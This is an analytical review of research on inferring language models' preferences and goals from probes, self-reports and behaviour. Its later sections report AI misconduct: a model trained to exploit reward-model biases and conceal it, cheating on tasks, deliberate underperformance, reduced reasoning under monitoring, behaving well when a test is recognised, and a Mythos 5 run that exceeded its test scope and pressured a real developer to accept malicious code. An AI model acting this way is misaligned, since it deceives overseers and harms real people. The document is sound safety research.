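In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) looked for preferences in the hidden states of two open models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B. They gave each model pairs of tasks from a pool of 6,000 and had it choose which one to complete. The pool included ordinary chat requests, competition maths problems and harmful requests. The researchers then fitted a utility to each task and trained a linear probe to predict that utility from a hidden state at the end of the request. They used 4,000 tasks to train the probe, 1,000 to choose its settings and 1,000 to test it.

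| | Gemma-3-27B | Qwen-3.5-122B |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with utilities, new tasks | 0.867 | 0.943 |
| Correlation with utilities, new topics | 0.834 | 0.872 |
| Evil persona reverses the ranking of harmful and benign tasks | After a reply, but not after the request alone | No, but the difference shrinks |
| Steering changes choices | From about 1% to about 99% | Little or no effect in a small pilot |

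A probe could do well just by detecting a task's topic, since a model's preferences depend heavily on it. The researchers therefore trained a text-only baseline on vectors from a separate text-encoding model. This baseline predicted the utilities less well than the probes did.

They also changed the model's preferences while keeping the tasks the same, by having it play different characters, or personas. The default persona is a helpful assistant, and the evil one was a man who enjoys cruelty for its own sake. The researchers paired 500 harmful requests with benign ones on the same topics, added replies that carried out each request, and applied the probe at the end of the reply. On average, harmful tasks scored 4.52 points lower than benign ones with Gemma as the Assistant, but 1.15 points higher with Gemma as the evil persona. The difference on the text-only baseline shrank from −3.23 to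 −1.01 but stayed negative. Another persona, an AI that believes it has experiences, reduced the probe's difference without reversing it.

The reversal occurred in only one of the four combinations of model and reading position. Another test gives broader support. The researchers told the models, for instance, that they loved maths but hated cheese, then offered them maths problems about cheese. The prompt did not specify how to weigh the two attitudes, yet changes in the probe's score correlated at 0.86 to 0.88 with changes in the models' choices.

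To test whether the direction affects choices, Gilg and colleagues added it to Gemma's hidden states over the words of one task and subtracted it over the words of the other. As they varied the strength from −6% to +6% of the hidden state's average size, the probability that Gemma chose the first task rose from about 1% to about 99%. Steering in a random direction had no effect. The researchers chose this range after seeing the results, but that choice is very unlikely to explain such a large change.

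Removing the direction, however, left 98 to 99% of Gemma's choices unchanged, and removing a random direction changed more of them. So although the direction can control Gemma's choices, other parts of the hidden state probably carry enough information to replace it.

The direction may also represent something broader than preference. It separated true statements from false ones in both models, although the researchers had trained the probe only on choices between tasks. When Gemma played a compulsive liar, false statements scored higher than true ones. The direction may represent how well a task or statement suits the character the model is playing.

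### When the probe and the choice disagree

This probe is trained on labels from the model's own choices, whereas a truth probe's labels come from facts about the world. Training therefore treats the choices as correct and counts any disagreement as the probe's error. A researcher who later interprets a disagreement as a hidden preference has to assume instead that the probe is right and the choice is wrong.

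Some disagreement is inevitable. If the probe's scores and the utilities are both roughly normally distributed, a correlation of 0.867 means that they put

$$\frac{\arccos(0.867)}{\pi} \approx 17\%$$

of random pairs of tasks in opposite orders. Among the 1,000 test tasks, that is more than 80,000 pairs. Most are probably close calls or mistakes, and it would be absurd to treat each of them as a preference that Gemma is hiding.

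Suppose Gemma consistently chooses the equation but the probe gives the story a much higher score. Gemma may prefer the story and choose the equation for another reason, or the probe may be wrong about this story. Telling which is true requires a third measure not used to train the probe, such as whether Gemma will give something up to write the story or works harder on the story than on the equation. Collecting more choices and probe scores won't help much.

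### Is there a preference beneath the personas?

Some writers describe all of a model's personas as masks worn by a single underlying agent, which they call the Shoggoth after a monster in H. P. Lovecraft's stories. If that agent had preferences of its own, a probe trained on one persona might also detect them in the others.

The probes did transfer to some extent. The evil persona's preferences correlated at −0.15 with the Assistant's, but a probe trained on the Assistant predicted the evil persona's preferences with a correlation of +0.24. This correlation is weak, but it suggests that the two personas represent what they favour in partly the same way, even though they favour different things.

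Gilg and colleagues then examined the probes' errors. They trained a probe on one persona, applied it to another, and controlled for the second persona's actual preferences. The residual correlated at 0.67 with the training persona's preferences and at 0.29 with the Assistant's. After they also controlled for the training persona's preferences, the Assistant's preferences fitted the remainder no better than those of several other characters, and slightly worse than those of a mathematician.

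This is evidence against a single true preference behind the personas, particularly one that resembles the default Assistant's. It doesn't rule one out, because the researchers compared the probes' predictions only with the preferences of the Assistant and six other personas. They could have missed a hidden agent with very different preferences.

Researchers could check the facts that the censored Qwen3 models gave when writing as an unbiased AI. But if Gemma chooses harmful tasks as one character and helpful tasks as another, researchers have no similar way to check which choices reflect its real preferences. It may be better to ask what Gemma prefers as a particular character than what it prefers overall.

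Even that may require a new probe for each character. Gilg and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen to be a sadist, which put the character in its weights rather than just in the prompt. Scores from the probe trained on the ordinary Assistant correlated at −0.10 with the sadist's preferences. If training changes what a model prefers, a probe made before the training may not detect the change.

### A reply begun against the model's preference

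*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes the experiment that comes closest to showing a masked preference. Researchers at Anthropic asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose between outcomes with no generally accepted right answer, such as improving animal welfare or keeping food cheap. When Claude had a clear preference, they wrote the start of its reply, choosing the option it had rejected, and let it continue.

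Immediately after the words naming that option, the Jacobian lens showed "BUT", in capitals. It appeared much more strongly than in three control conditions, in which the reply began with:

- the option Claude preferred;
- a factual error, such as the wrong capital city;
- an implausible preference for someone else, such as a campaigner on the cost of living who wants dearer food.

"BUT" was also much weaker in the base model, before its training as an assistant.

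Claude did not object. In 88% of cases it went on to argue for the option it had rejected, and in 11% it ended its reply. In the one remaining case it changed course, but only to say that it had no preferences. When the reply began with a factual error or an implausible preference attributed to someone else, Claude argued for the wrong option only 3% of the time. A general inability to contradict words that researchers put in its reply therefore does not explain why it failed to do so for its own preferences.

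The finding is useful because, unlike the probe in Gemma, the lens was not trained on the model's choices, so its agreement with them is not built in. "BUT" could show that Claude's original preference is still active while its words support the other option. If so, training may have taught Claude not to press its own views on contested questions, which would be a form of suppression.

"BUT" might instead reflect only that the reply is not what Claude would have written, although the weaker reaction to factual errors counts against this. Or Claude might be preparing a caveat, since arguments for the less popular side often begin by conceding something to the other. Researchers could distinguish between the explanations by removing the direction for "BUT" to see whether the caveats disappear from Claude's argument, and by checking whether "BUT" is stronger when Claude's original preference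 was stronger.

### What models say they like and what they choose

Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, compared what three Claude models said they wanted to talk about with what they chose to read. They first asked each model open questions about its interests, 300 times in all. Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 often mentioned consciousness. They then let the models explore four virtual rooms, each with 20 letters. One room had letters on the model's stated interests, and the others had coding problems, repetitive tasks and criticism of the model.

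In some sessions, the room with the model's favourite topics cost 20 coins to enter and the room with criticism cost 2. In others, entering the favourite room earned 2 coins and entering the criticism room earned 20. The table gives the share of letters that the models read in their favourite room. A model that read at random would score 25%.

| Model | No coins | Favourite room costs most | Favourite room pays least |
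|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 42% | 36% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55% | 28% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 26% | 27% | about 19% |

Words and choices agreed fairly well for Opus 4, and for Sonnet 4 when there were no coins, but hardly at all for Sonnet 3.7. The results with coins are hard to interpret because nobody told the models what the coins were for, and the models paid or earned them for entering a room, whether or not they read anything there. Some models went in and out of the best-paid room without reading. Each figure also comes from only ten sessions.

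The same models described themselves inconsistently on a wellbeing questionnaire scored from 42 to 294. When Tagliabue and Dung asked Opus 4 to put its answers in a code block, its average score rose from 178 to 204, although repeated runs with the same wording had a standard deviation of only about 5. Its answers within each format were consistent with one another, so a researcher who used only one format would have had no reason to doubt the self-report.

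Slama and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, tested how five leading models ranked 72 possible donation recipients. Rankings based on pairwise choices correlated at 0.91 to 0.92 with rankings the models gave directly. The models' advice to users about where to donate followed their preferences even more closely, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. The models also refused more often to give advice about recipients they ranked lower, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83.

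The agreement mostly disappeared when the models had to perform tasks. The researchers told the models that correct answers to reading questions would earn money for a given recipient. Two models were slightly more accurate for recipients they preferred, one was less accurate, and two showed no clear difference. On complex tasks where the models acted as agents, preferences had no detectable effect.

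Advising someone where to donate is almost the same task as saying which recipient one prefers, so the high correlations for advice are not surprising. They show that the models answer similar questions consistently. How hard the models work is a more independent measure, and greater effort for the recipients they had chosen would be stronger evidence of a preference.

### Preferences as incentives

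In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether models' preferences act as incentives. They fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, and the utilities predicted new choices with an average accuracy of 94%. Then they asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, translations and technical incident reports for a competition. If the model's entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. Other language models judged pairs of entries without knowing which outcome was at stake.

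The entry written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 48.7 to 53.6%. The difference from 50% could easily be chance, and even the upper limit would be a small effect. Urging the models to do well produced the winning entry in 76.8% of comparisons, so the test could detect better work. When success would fund something harmful, the models did worse than when the prompt mentioned no cause, winning 40.5% of the time.

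Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices are not evidence that a model's preferences motivate it in other settings. That seems right, but the result doesn't show that the models lack preferences. A conscientious translator might prefer one charity to another and still translate equally well for both, and developers train models to be helpful whatever cause the work serves. The models' weaker work for harmful causes shows that consequences can affect their effort, but it may reflect training against harm in general more than the models' own ranking of outcomes.

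The evidence on effort is also mixed. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that models' persistence in an agentic task did depend on who would receive the resulting donation. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) tested choices instead of effort, using preferences fitted to models' answers to predict what they would choose in the final round of games, when they no longer had to plan ahead. The predictions differed from the actual choices most consistently in how much money the models made for themselves.

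Researchers can make choices more informative by giving them consequences. In *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), 20 models had to perform the tasks they chose. The models had similar preferences over questions and over tasks from different occupations. This agreement makes the choices less likely to be arbitrary, though similar training could give all the models the same answering habits.

### The beliefs behind a choice

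A choice depends on beliefs as well as preferences. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, studied this with medical decisions. Let $p$ be the probability that a patient is ill, according to the model, $c_{FN}$ the cost it attaches to missing an illness, and $c_{FP}$ the cost of a false alarm. If the model has to decide one way or the other, it should diagnose the illness when

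$$\frac{c_{FN}}{c_{FP}} > \frac{1-p}{p}.$$

If the model diagnoses the illness after assigning it a probability of 20%, its choice implies that it treats a missed illness as more than four times as bad as a false alarm. If it assigned a probability of 50%, the choice implies only that it treats a missed illness as worse. The same diagnosis therefore implies different preferences, depending on the probability the model assigned.

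Yamin and colleagues asked GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout separately for their probabilities and their decisions, which could include deferring the diagnosis. The researchers used both to estimate the costs that best explained the decisions, then asked the models what costs they would use. The models' decisions were fairly consistent with the estimated costs, but all the models described those costs poorly. Telling the models to use particular costs did not reliably make them do so.

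The same problem affects choices between tasks. A model that picks the equation over the story may prefer equations, or it may expect to do better on the equation. To tell these apart, researchers could draw on Yamin and colleagues' method and ask the model separately how likely it is to succeed at each task. The answer would be another self-report, but researchers could check it by having the model do both tasks.

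## Judging an agent's goal from its actions and its internal states

Separating beliefs from preferences is even harder when an agent takes many steps towards something. If the agent misses a target, it may not have been trying to reach it, it may lack the skill, or it may have misread the scene. If it hits the target, it may have been pursuing something else that happened to lead there. Psychologists agree that an infant who reaches to A for a toy hidden at B wants the toy, but with an AI agent, the goal is in doubt as well.

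### Many goals fit the same actions

Suppose an agent can open one of two boxes, and knows that one contains a coin and the other a key. Let $p$ be the probability it gives to the coin being in the left box, and let $u_c$ and $u_k$ be the values it places on the coin and the key. It should open the left box if

$$p\,u_c + (1-p)\,u_k > (1-p)\,u_c + p\,u_k, \quad \text{that is, if} \quad (2p-1)(u_c-u_k) > 0.$$

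Different combinations of goal and belief can produce the same action. An agent that opens the left box may want the coin and expect to find it there, or it may want the key and expect to find that there. Watching the agent repeat the choice won't show which it wants. An observer has to find out what the agent believes or change that belief, for instance by taking the lids off so the agent can see inside before choosing.

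Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) prove more general limits in *The limits of predicting agents from behaviour*. As Arghal and colleagues summarise the result, an observer's inferences about an agent's goals are strictly limited when the agent's internal model of the world differs from the real environment, or when the environment changes. In 2016, however, Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh showed that behavioural experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal if the observer designs the environments. Their proof assumes an agent that sees everything, pursues its goal perfectly and generalises perfectly, which excludes the failures that make the inference hard in practice.

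### How much of its skill an agent uses

A poor score may reflect a lack of skill or a failure to use it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two by measuring goal-directedness relative to capability. They test a model on simple subtasks to find out what it can do, work out how well it should do on a larger task if it used those abilities fully, and compare this with how well it does. In outline,

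$$\text{goal-directedness} = \frac{\text{actual score} - \text{score from acting at random}}{\text{score its abilities allow} - \text{score from acting at random}}.$$

Suppose a model has to find the tallest of several blocks with a ruler that gives slightly different readings each time. It can take readings and average them, so it could score 90, while guessing would score 20. If it takes one reading per block and scores 55, its goal-directedness is $(55-20)/(90-20) = 0.5$. A weaker model that cannot average and could score at most 55 would have a goal-directedness of 1 for the same performance.

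Everitt and colleagues tested models on four tasks and found that most were not fully goal-directed. The models may not always make the effort. But combining several abilities may itself be an ability that the subtasks don't test, and a model that lacks it would seem not to be trying fully. The measure can also overestimate goal-directedness. If a model deliberately does badly on the subtasks, it will seem less able than it is, and its poor score on the main task will look like the best it can do.

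The measure also requires a specified goal. It shows how fully a model pursues the goal it was given, so a low score could come from a model that makes little effort or from one that is pursuing a different goal.

### An agent in a maze

Arghal and colleagues studied misperception in an agent run by GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. The agent had to cross a square grid to reach a goal cell. It saw the whole grid as text, with one symbol per cell, and chose at each step whether to move up, down, left or right. The grids measured from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 cells and ranged from open rooms to mazes without loops.

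The main experiment had four steps:

1. The agent attempted each grid several times. A search algorithm found the shortest routes, and the researchers counted a move as right if it lay on one of them.
2. The researchers saved hidden states from the end of the prompt, before the agent started to reason about its next move. They trained a probe that received these hidden states together with the coordinates of one cell, and predicted what the cell contained.
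3. They applied the probe to every cell to build a decoded map. They placed the agent and the goal in the cells where the probe thought each was most likely to be.
4. They found the best moves on the decoded map and checked whether the agent had made them.

If a move is wrong on the true grid but right on the decoded map, the agent may have been pursuing the goal with an inaccurate map of the grid.

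A nonlinear probe identified about 70% of cells correctly, and 75.7% on 11 × 11 grids. It was much better at finding the agent and the goal than the walls. Even on the largest grids, its best guesses for the agent and the goal were on average less than two steps from their true positions.

| Grid | Moves right on the true grid | Moves right on the decoded map | Wrong moves that were right on the decoded map |
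|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | 97.3% | 90.1% | 48.3% |
| 9 × 9 | 95.2% | 88.2% | 42.4% |
| 11 × 11 | 84.1% | 77.3% | 74.2% |
| 13 × 13 | 79.4% | 78.5% | 64.5% |
| 15 × 15 | 78.7% | 78.5% | 60.1% |
| Average | 86.9% | 82.5% | 57.9% |

Arghal and colleagues call the figure in the last column "recovery". They conclude that a substantial share of the agent's failures came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

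A linear probe identified only 39.1% of cells on 11 × 11 grids, which the researchers take as evidence that the model encodes the grid nonlinearly. However, their linear probe could not have reproduced a maze whatever the hidden states contained. Because it adds a contribution from the hidden state to one from the coordinates, it can only divide any one grid into a few regions with straight borders. When the researchers trained probes to predict the agent's distance from the goal, a linear probe did about as well as a nonlinear one. Before the model reasoned, the two explained 42% and 40% of the variation in distance.

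The nonlinear probe's score also includes cells that a probe could get right from their coordinates alone. In the example grids, walls run all the way round the edge, which makes up 40 of the 121 cells in an 11 × 11 grid. The positions of the agent and the goal change from grid to grid, so the probe's accuracy on them is better evidence that the hidden states contain a map.

### Do the agent's mistakes fit its own map?

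Luck would account for some of the 58% recovery, because some wrong moves would be right on the decoded map by chance. If the decoded map were unrelated to the agent's mistakes and made only one of the four moves right at each position, about 25% of wrong moves would match it. If the goal lies diagonally across an open room, two of the four moves are right, and the figure rises to 50%. It would also be 50% in a corridor if the agent never walked into walls, since it could only go forwards or back.

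The average of 58% is above this range, but recovery in mazes without loops was only 37.4%, which chance could explain. Recovery was highest, at 88.4% and 82.4%, on grids with few walls, where the agent made few mistakes.

Even the high figures could also arise if the agent sees all the walls but sometimes heads straight for the goal without planning a way round them. The probe often misses walls, and heading straight for the goal is often right on a map with missing walls. The agent's careless moves will therefore look like sensible moves by an agent that hasn't noticed the walls. This means recovery can't show whether the agent misread the grid or the probe decoded the agent's internal states wrongly. Researchers could check this by deleting walls at random from the true grid, as often as the probe misses them. If the agent's wrong moves fit those grids as well as they fit the decoded map,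 the decoded map doesn't help explain the moves.

Overall, the agent's moves fit the true grid better than the decoded map (87% versus 83%). The difference is clearer among moves that were right on only one of the two. The paper's figures imply that on 7 × 7 grids, 8.6% of all moves were right only on the true grid and 1.3% only on the decoded map. On 15 × 15 grids, the figures were almost equal, at 13.1% and 12.8%. If the decoded map faithfully copied the agent's beliefs, and the agent acted on those beliefs, its moves should have fit the decoded map better.

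Arghal and colleagues suggest this was because they reduced a blurred map to a single position for the agent and another for the goal. When they allowed 3, 5 or 10 candidate positions, the decoded maps accounted for more of the agent's moves than the true grid did. This is reasonable in principle, since an agent that is unsure where the goal is should take all the likely places into account. But if a move counts as right when it suits any of the candidates, adding candidates can raise the score but never lower it. A fair comparison would give the true grid the same number of candidate positions, scattered around the real ones.

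The researchers also tried to decode the agent's plan. Their best decoder predicted the agent's next move correctly 41.5% of the time before the agent reasoned and 66.5% afterward. From the hidden states before reasoning, it predicted the next five moves correctly in 7.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. Random guessing is a weak baseline because routes tend to continue in the same direction. If the agent continues straight 60% of the time, a decoder that gets the first move right 41.5% of the time and then repeats it will get all five right in $0.415 \times 0.6^4 \approx 5.4\%$ of cases. Most of the apparent foresight could therefore come from decoding only the first move.

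### What changing the hidden states did

To test whether the agent uses the map, Arghal and colleagues ran patching experiments on 7 × 7 grids. They moved the agent or the goal so that no move was right in both versions of the grid, and kept only cases where the agent had moved correctly in both. They then replaced hidden states from one version with those from the other. In 456 runs, replacing them in a single layer never changed the agent's move.

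Replacing the activations in every layer at once changed the move, but only at the grid's symbols or just before the answer. Replacing them at the grid's symbols is much like showing the model the other grid. Replacing them just before the answer may only carry over a move the model had already chosen for the other grid. Neither result shows that the agent uses the map that the probe found at the end of the prompt.

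The agent may not need that map. It can look back at the grid in the prompt while it reasons, so the information at the end of the prompt may be a by-product of reading. The researchers conclude that the task information is spread across layers and leave the causal question open. After the agent has reasoned, the accuracy of decoding the map falls from 75% to 60%.

### A goal written in the prompt

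The prompt in these experiments instructed the agent to reach the square marked G by the shortest route, and the probe learned to locate that square from the agent's hidden states. An agent instructed to avoid G would also need to represent its location, so finding G in the hidden states does not show that the agent's goal is to reach it. The experiment assumes that goal and tests whether the agent's mistakes are consistent with it.

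Arghal and colleagues found something closer to an unstated goal when they put a key in the grid. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door, the agent no longer needed the key but still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. When two routes were equally short and one passed the key, the agent picked it up 67.3% of the time.

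Someone who saw only these actions might conclude that the agent had a second goal of collecting keys. The researchers suggest instead that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. A simpler possibility is that the agent was following an instruction that didn't apply. The prompt described keys and doors even when there was no door, and stressed that the agent must pick up the key before opening one. To distinguish these explanations, the researchers could leave out the instruction, or replace the key with an object that has no association with games and describe it in the same way.

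### Finding a goal that researchers have hidden

A stricter test of goal inference needs a goal that the researchers know and the observers do not. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) set up such a test in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. They trained a language model on documents describing supposed biases in reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. One supposed bias was giving recipes higher scores if they contained chocolate. The researchers then trained the model to exploit some of the biases and to conceal that it was doing so. The model also exploited other biases that it had only read about.

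That last result is behavioural, and it is good evidence of a general objective. A learned habit of adding chocolate would not explain why the model exploited a bias it had never been trained to exploit. But the researchers could run this test only because they already knew which biases to look for.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing how it had been trained, and three of them found the objective. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders to interpret hidden states, searched the training data, and tried prompts designed to get around the concealment. One such prompting method had the model write the user's side of the conversation, where it revealed more, as did the secret-keeping models of Cywiński and colleagues. The fourth team, which could only send the model prompts and read its replies, did not find the objective.

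The three successful teams had the training data as well as the model's weights, and the data contained documents about the biases that the model was exploiting. We therefore cannot credit the hidden states with the whole difference. A developer who investigates an objective that nobody planted will have no such documents. Luck or skill may also have contributed, since only one team was unsuccessful.

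The Anthropic researchers who developed the Jacobian lens used it on two models with planted objectives. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that the readout included "reward" and "bias" for a model trained to appease the biases of reward models, and "secretly" and "trick" for a model trained to write malicious code. Such words could give an investigator a first idea of what to look for.

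A word can appear in the readout because the model is thinking about something without pursuing it. A model that has read many documents about biased reward models might have "bias" in its readout because it recognises an opportunity to exploit one, even if it has no inclination to do so. Marks and colleagues trained their model in two stages, which suggests a control. The readout can be checked after the first stage, when the model had read about the biases but had not yet learned to exploit them. If the same words appear just as strongly then, they reflect knowledge of the biases and not the objective. If they appear only after the second stage, they are much better evidence of the objective.

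"Secretly" is more informative in this respect because it describes how the model is acting, not just the subject matter. Code that looks harmless could contain a flaw that the model introduced by mistake or on purpose, and the code alone may not show which. The readout gives a reason to suspect intent, but testing is still needed to show that the code is harmful.

In May 2026, Jordan Taylor, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), gave his personal view that investigators in such audits can usually find hidden goals that a model has been designed to have and is aware of, either by examining its internal states or by writing the start of its reply. This may not hold for other goals, because planted goals can leave unusually clear traces, as the early results of Cywiński and colleagues showed, and a goal that a model cannot describe may never appear as a word in a lens.

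### When the agent recognises a test

Behavioural tests rely on an agent acting in the test as it would elsewhere. An agent that recognises the test and wants to pass it may behave well whatever its goal. The observer doesn't know whether the agent believes its actions have real consequences, just as the observer in the two-box example didn't know what the agent believed about the coin.

This problem has grown quickly. According to the essay *where we are on evaluation awareness*, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned in 10 to 15% of behavioural audits that it might be in a test, compared with 1 to 3% for earlier models. AISI's report *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) describes pre-release tests of much newer models. The Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技 reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that in 96% of the runs of one test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it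 was being evaluated.

To see why this matters, compare a model with a harmless goal, which always behaves well, with one that has a harmful goal and behaves well only when it recognises a test. Let $r$ be the probability that the second model recognises a given test. If the tests are independent, $n$ good results change the odds that the goal is harmful as follows:

$$\text{odds after } n \text{ good results} = \text{odds before} \times r^n.$$

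Three good results reduce the odds a thousandfold when $r = 0.1$, but when $r = 0.96$, 20 good results reduce them only to 44% of their original value.

This is a worst case, because a model can consider that something might be a test without concluding that it is, and it may behave identically either way. It would also help to know how often Mythos 5.2 considers the possibility in ordinary use. If it does so nearly as often there, the thought does not help it distinguish tests from ordinary use.

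A model's written reasoning is also losing some of its value as evidence of its goal. AISI found that, without writing out any steps, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The limit for the models tested earlier was about 6 minutes. An innocent written record reveals less about an agent's goal when the agent can work out more without writing. OpenAI also found that its agents wrote much less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching.

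Telling a model that it is being tested can show whether recognising a test changes its behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, peralice (2026) tried this with a task that tempts models to cheat. Adding a sentence that said the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work tentative, and it covers one task. The sentence may also have hinted that behaviour mattered, in which case the model was following an implied instruction. Either way, Fable 5.2 evidently cheated much more often than it needed to, so lack of skill does not explain most of its cheating.

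A model's hidden states can show that it recognises a test even when it doesn't mention the test. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) describes asking the model directly as the usual approach, but the question itself may prompt the model to think about tests for the first time.

Anthropic has used internal readouts for this purpose in its audits of new models. LessWrong author cheema (2026) discusses the results in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. An AI investigator examined the readouts for each conversation, and another model scored how far they linked recognition of a test to a choice the audited model made. Scores reached the threshold in 43% of conversations for Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema points out that we cannot tell from these percentages whether the models behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much. A link that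 one model identifies in another's readouts is also weaker evidence than an intervention.

The Anthropic researchers did intervene in their work on the Jacobian lens. In some tests, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional", and removing these representations could bring out malicious behaviour that the model had not otherwise shown. Removing them is the most direct way to find out whether recognising a test is responsible for good behaviour, because the test itself stays the same. But the idea that a request is fake may also help a model notice that something is wrong with the request, so a model without that idea may be easier to lead astray in real use too. Removing other representations of similar strength, including ones related to suspicion but not to tests, would help separate these explanations.

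### A real case of the same ambiguity

In the summer of 2026, AISI tested Claude Mythos 5's hacking skills by asking it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model had internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) records that in 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations. In one incident, it used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer to accept malicious code.

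The model often reasoned that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. If it really believed this, it had misunderstood the situation, and its actions reveal little about whether it would harm real people. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, using simulated copies of the original test. The model gave invalid reasons for thinking the people were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

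This is strong evidence against simple misperception, but not quite conclusive, because a model can answer a direct question correctly without using that information when it acts. The models in the studies of factual recall often failed this way. A readout taken while Mythos 5 was planning an attack could help test for misperception. If its hidden states represented the targets as real, and changing this representation made no difference to the attack, misperception would not be the cause. If they represented the targets as simulated, misperception would remain a possible explanation, though not necessarily an excuse. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend counting such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

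Newer models behaved better, but good behaviour is ambiguous in the same way as bad behaviour. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a disagreement between Anthropic and AISI over whether the improvement came from better training or from the models recognising the tests. More good results in the same simulations would fit both explanations equally well.

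## When internal and behavioural measures count as converging evidence

To find out whether models newer than Mythos 5 behave better because of their training or because they recognise the tests, researchers need a second measurement that would come out differently under the two explanations.

*Operationism and the Concept of Perception* (Garner, Hake and Eriksen, 1956) used the term converging operations for procedures that together distinguish between possible explanations of a result. Psychologists at the time were arguing over why people have to see a taboo word for longer than an ordinary one before they report it. People might be slower to perceive the word, or they might perceive it and be reluctant to say it, which would make this a case of masked competence. Testing more taboo words doesn't help, since both explanations predict the same delay. But a researcher could teach people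 to say an ordinary word when they see a taboo one, and a taboo word when they see an ordinary one. If the delay comes from perception, it should still occur when the taboo word is on the screen. If it comes from reluctance, it should occur when the ordinary word is on the screen, because people then have to say the taboo one.

In the second case, people are slow with taboo words in one experiment and with ordinary words in the other, but these opposite results together support a single explanation. Two measures can also agree without ruling anything out, as the agent's wrong moves and the decoded map may have done in the grid-world study.

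Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, compare using a single procedure to looking into a distorted room with one eye. Rooms of many different shapes would produce the same image. Opening the other eye, unlike looking again through the same one, rules out most of these shapes because it sees the room from a different position.

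Internal and behavioural measures can support each other, as in an experiment with the board game Othello. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, describes how Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to play the game, then trained probes to detect from its hidden states which squares held black or white tiles. Good moves alone could come from memorised sequences, and a successful probe could be detecting information that the network doesn't use. The researchers therefore changed the hidden state so that the probe classified a black tile as white, and the network then made moves that suited the altered board. Neither memorised sequences nor unused information would explain this result.

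### Two goals and two methods

Campbell and Fiske, writing about tests of personality and ability, argued that a test score reflects both the trait the test is meant to measure and the method it uses. To separate the two, researchers need to measure at least two traits by at least two methods.

Suppose a company has 60 versions of an AI agent that books flights. Researchers suspect that some versions favour a particular airline and some favour short journeys. They measure each preference both by how much extra the agent pays to satisfy it and with a probe on the agent's hidden states. The table gives invented correlations between these measures across the 60 versions. The figures in brackets are correlations between a measure and a repeat of it.

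| | Airline, bookings | Speed, bookings | Airline, probe | Speed, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, bookings | (0.85) | | | |
| Speed, bookings | 0.35 | (0.88) | | |
| Airline, probe | 0.55 | 0.12 | (0.90) | |
| Speed, probe | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.40 | (0.92) |

Campbell and Fiske propose four criteria:

1. Two measures of the same trait should correlate substantially. Here the correlations are 0.55 for the airline and 0.50 for speed.
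2. These correlations should be higher than those between different traits measured by different methods, which are 0.12 and 0.15.
3. They should also be higher than the correlations between different traits measured by the same method, which are 0.35 and 0.40.
4. The traits should be related to one another in the same pattern whichever methods are used. Checking this requires at least three traits.

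The results in the table meet the first three conditions. They would have failed the third if the two probe scores had correlated with each other at 0.85, because both probes would then be measuring much the same thing, perhaps the agent's confidence, despite their different labels.

Published data often failed in this way. One early study measured hunger and thirst in laboratory animals with an activity wheel and with an obstruction box, where an animal must get past an obstacle to reach what it wants. In the wheel, hunger and thirst correlated at 0.87, about as highly as repeated measurements of each (0.83 and 0.92). But hunger in the wheel and hunger in the box correlated at only 0.48. The wheel seems to have measured mainly how active an animal was. Similarly, schoolchildren's ratings of their classmates' courtesy correlated at 0.74 with their ratings of honesty, but at only 0.13 with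 a word-association test of courtesy.

Whether something counts as a trait or a method depends on the researcher's purpose. An agent's tendency to pick whichever option comes first is a source of error when measuring its taste in airlines, but another researcher might want to study that tendency. *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, a recent attempt to modernise the matrix, lists this ambiguity among the problems that still limit the matrix's use.

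The matrix is also difficult to apply to AI because a correlation needs many cases, and researchers often have only one model. They could create more cases by giving the model different personas or fine-tuning it in different ways, but these versions would share most of their weights, so 60 of them may provide much less evidence than 60 separately trained models.

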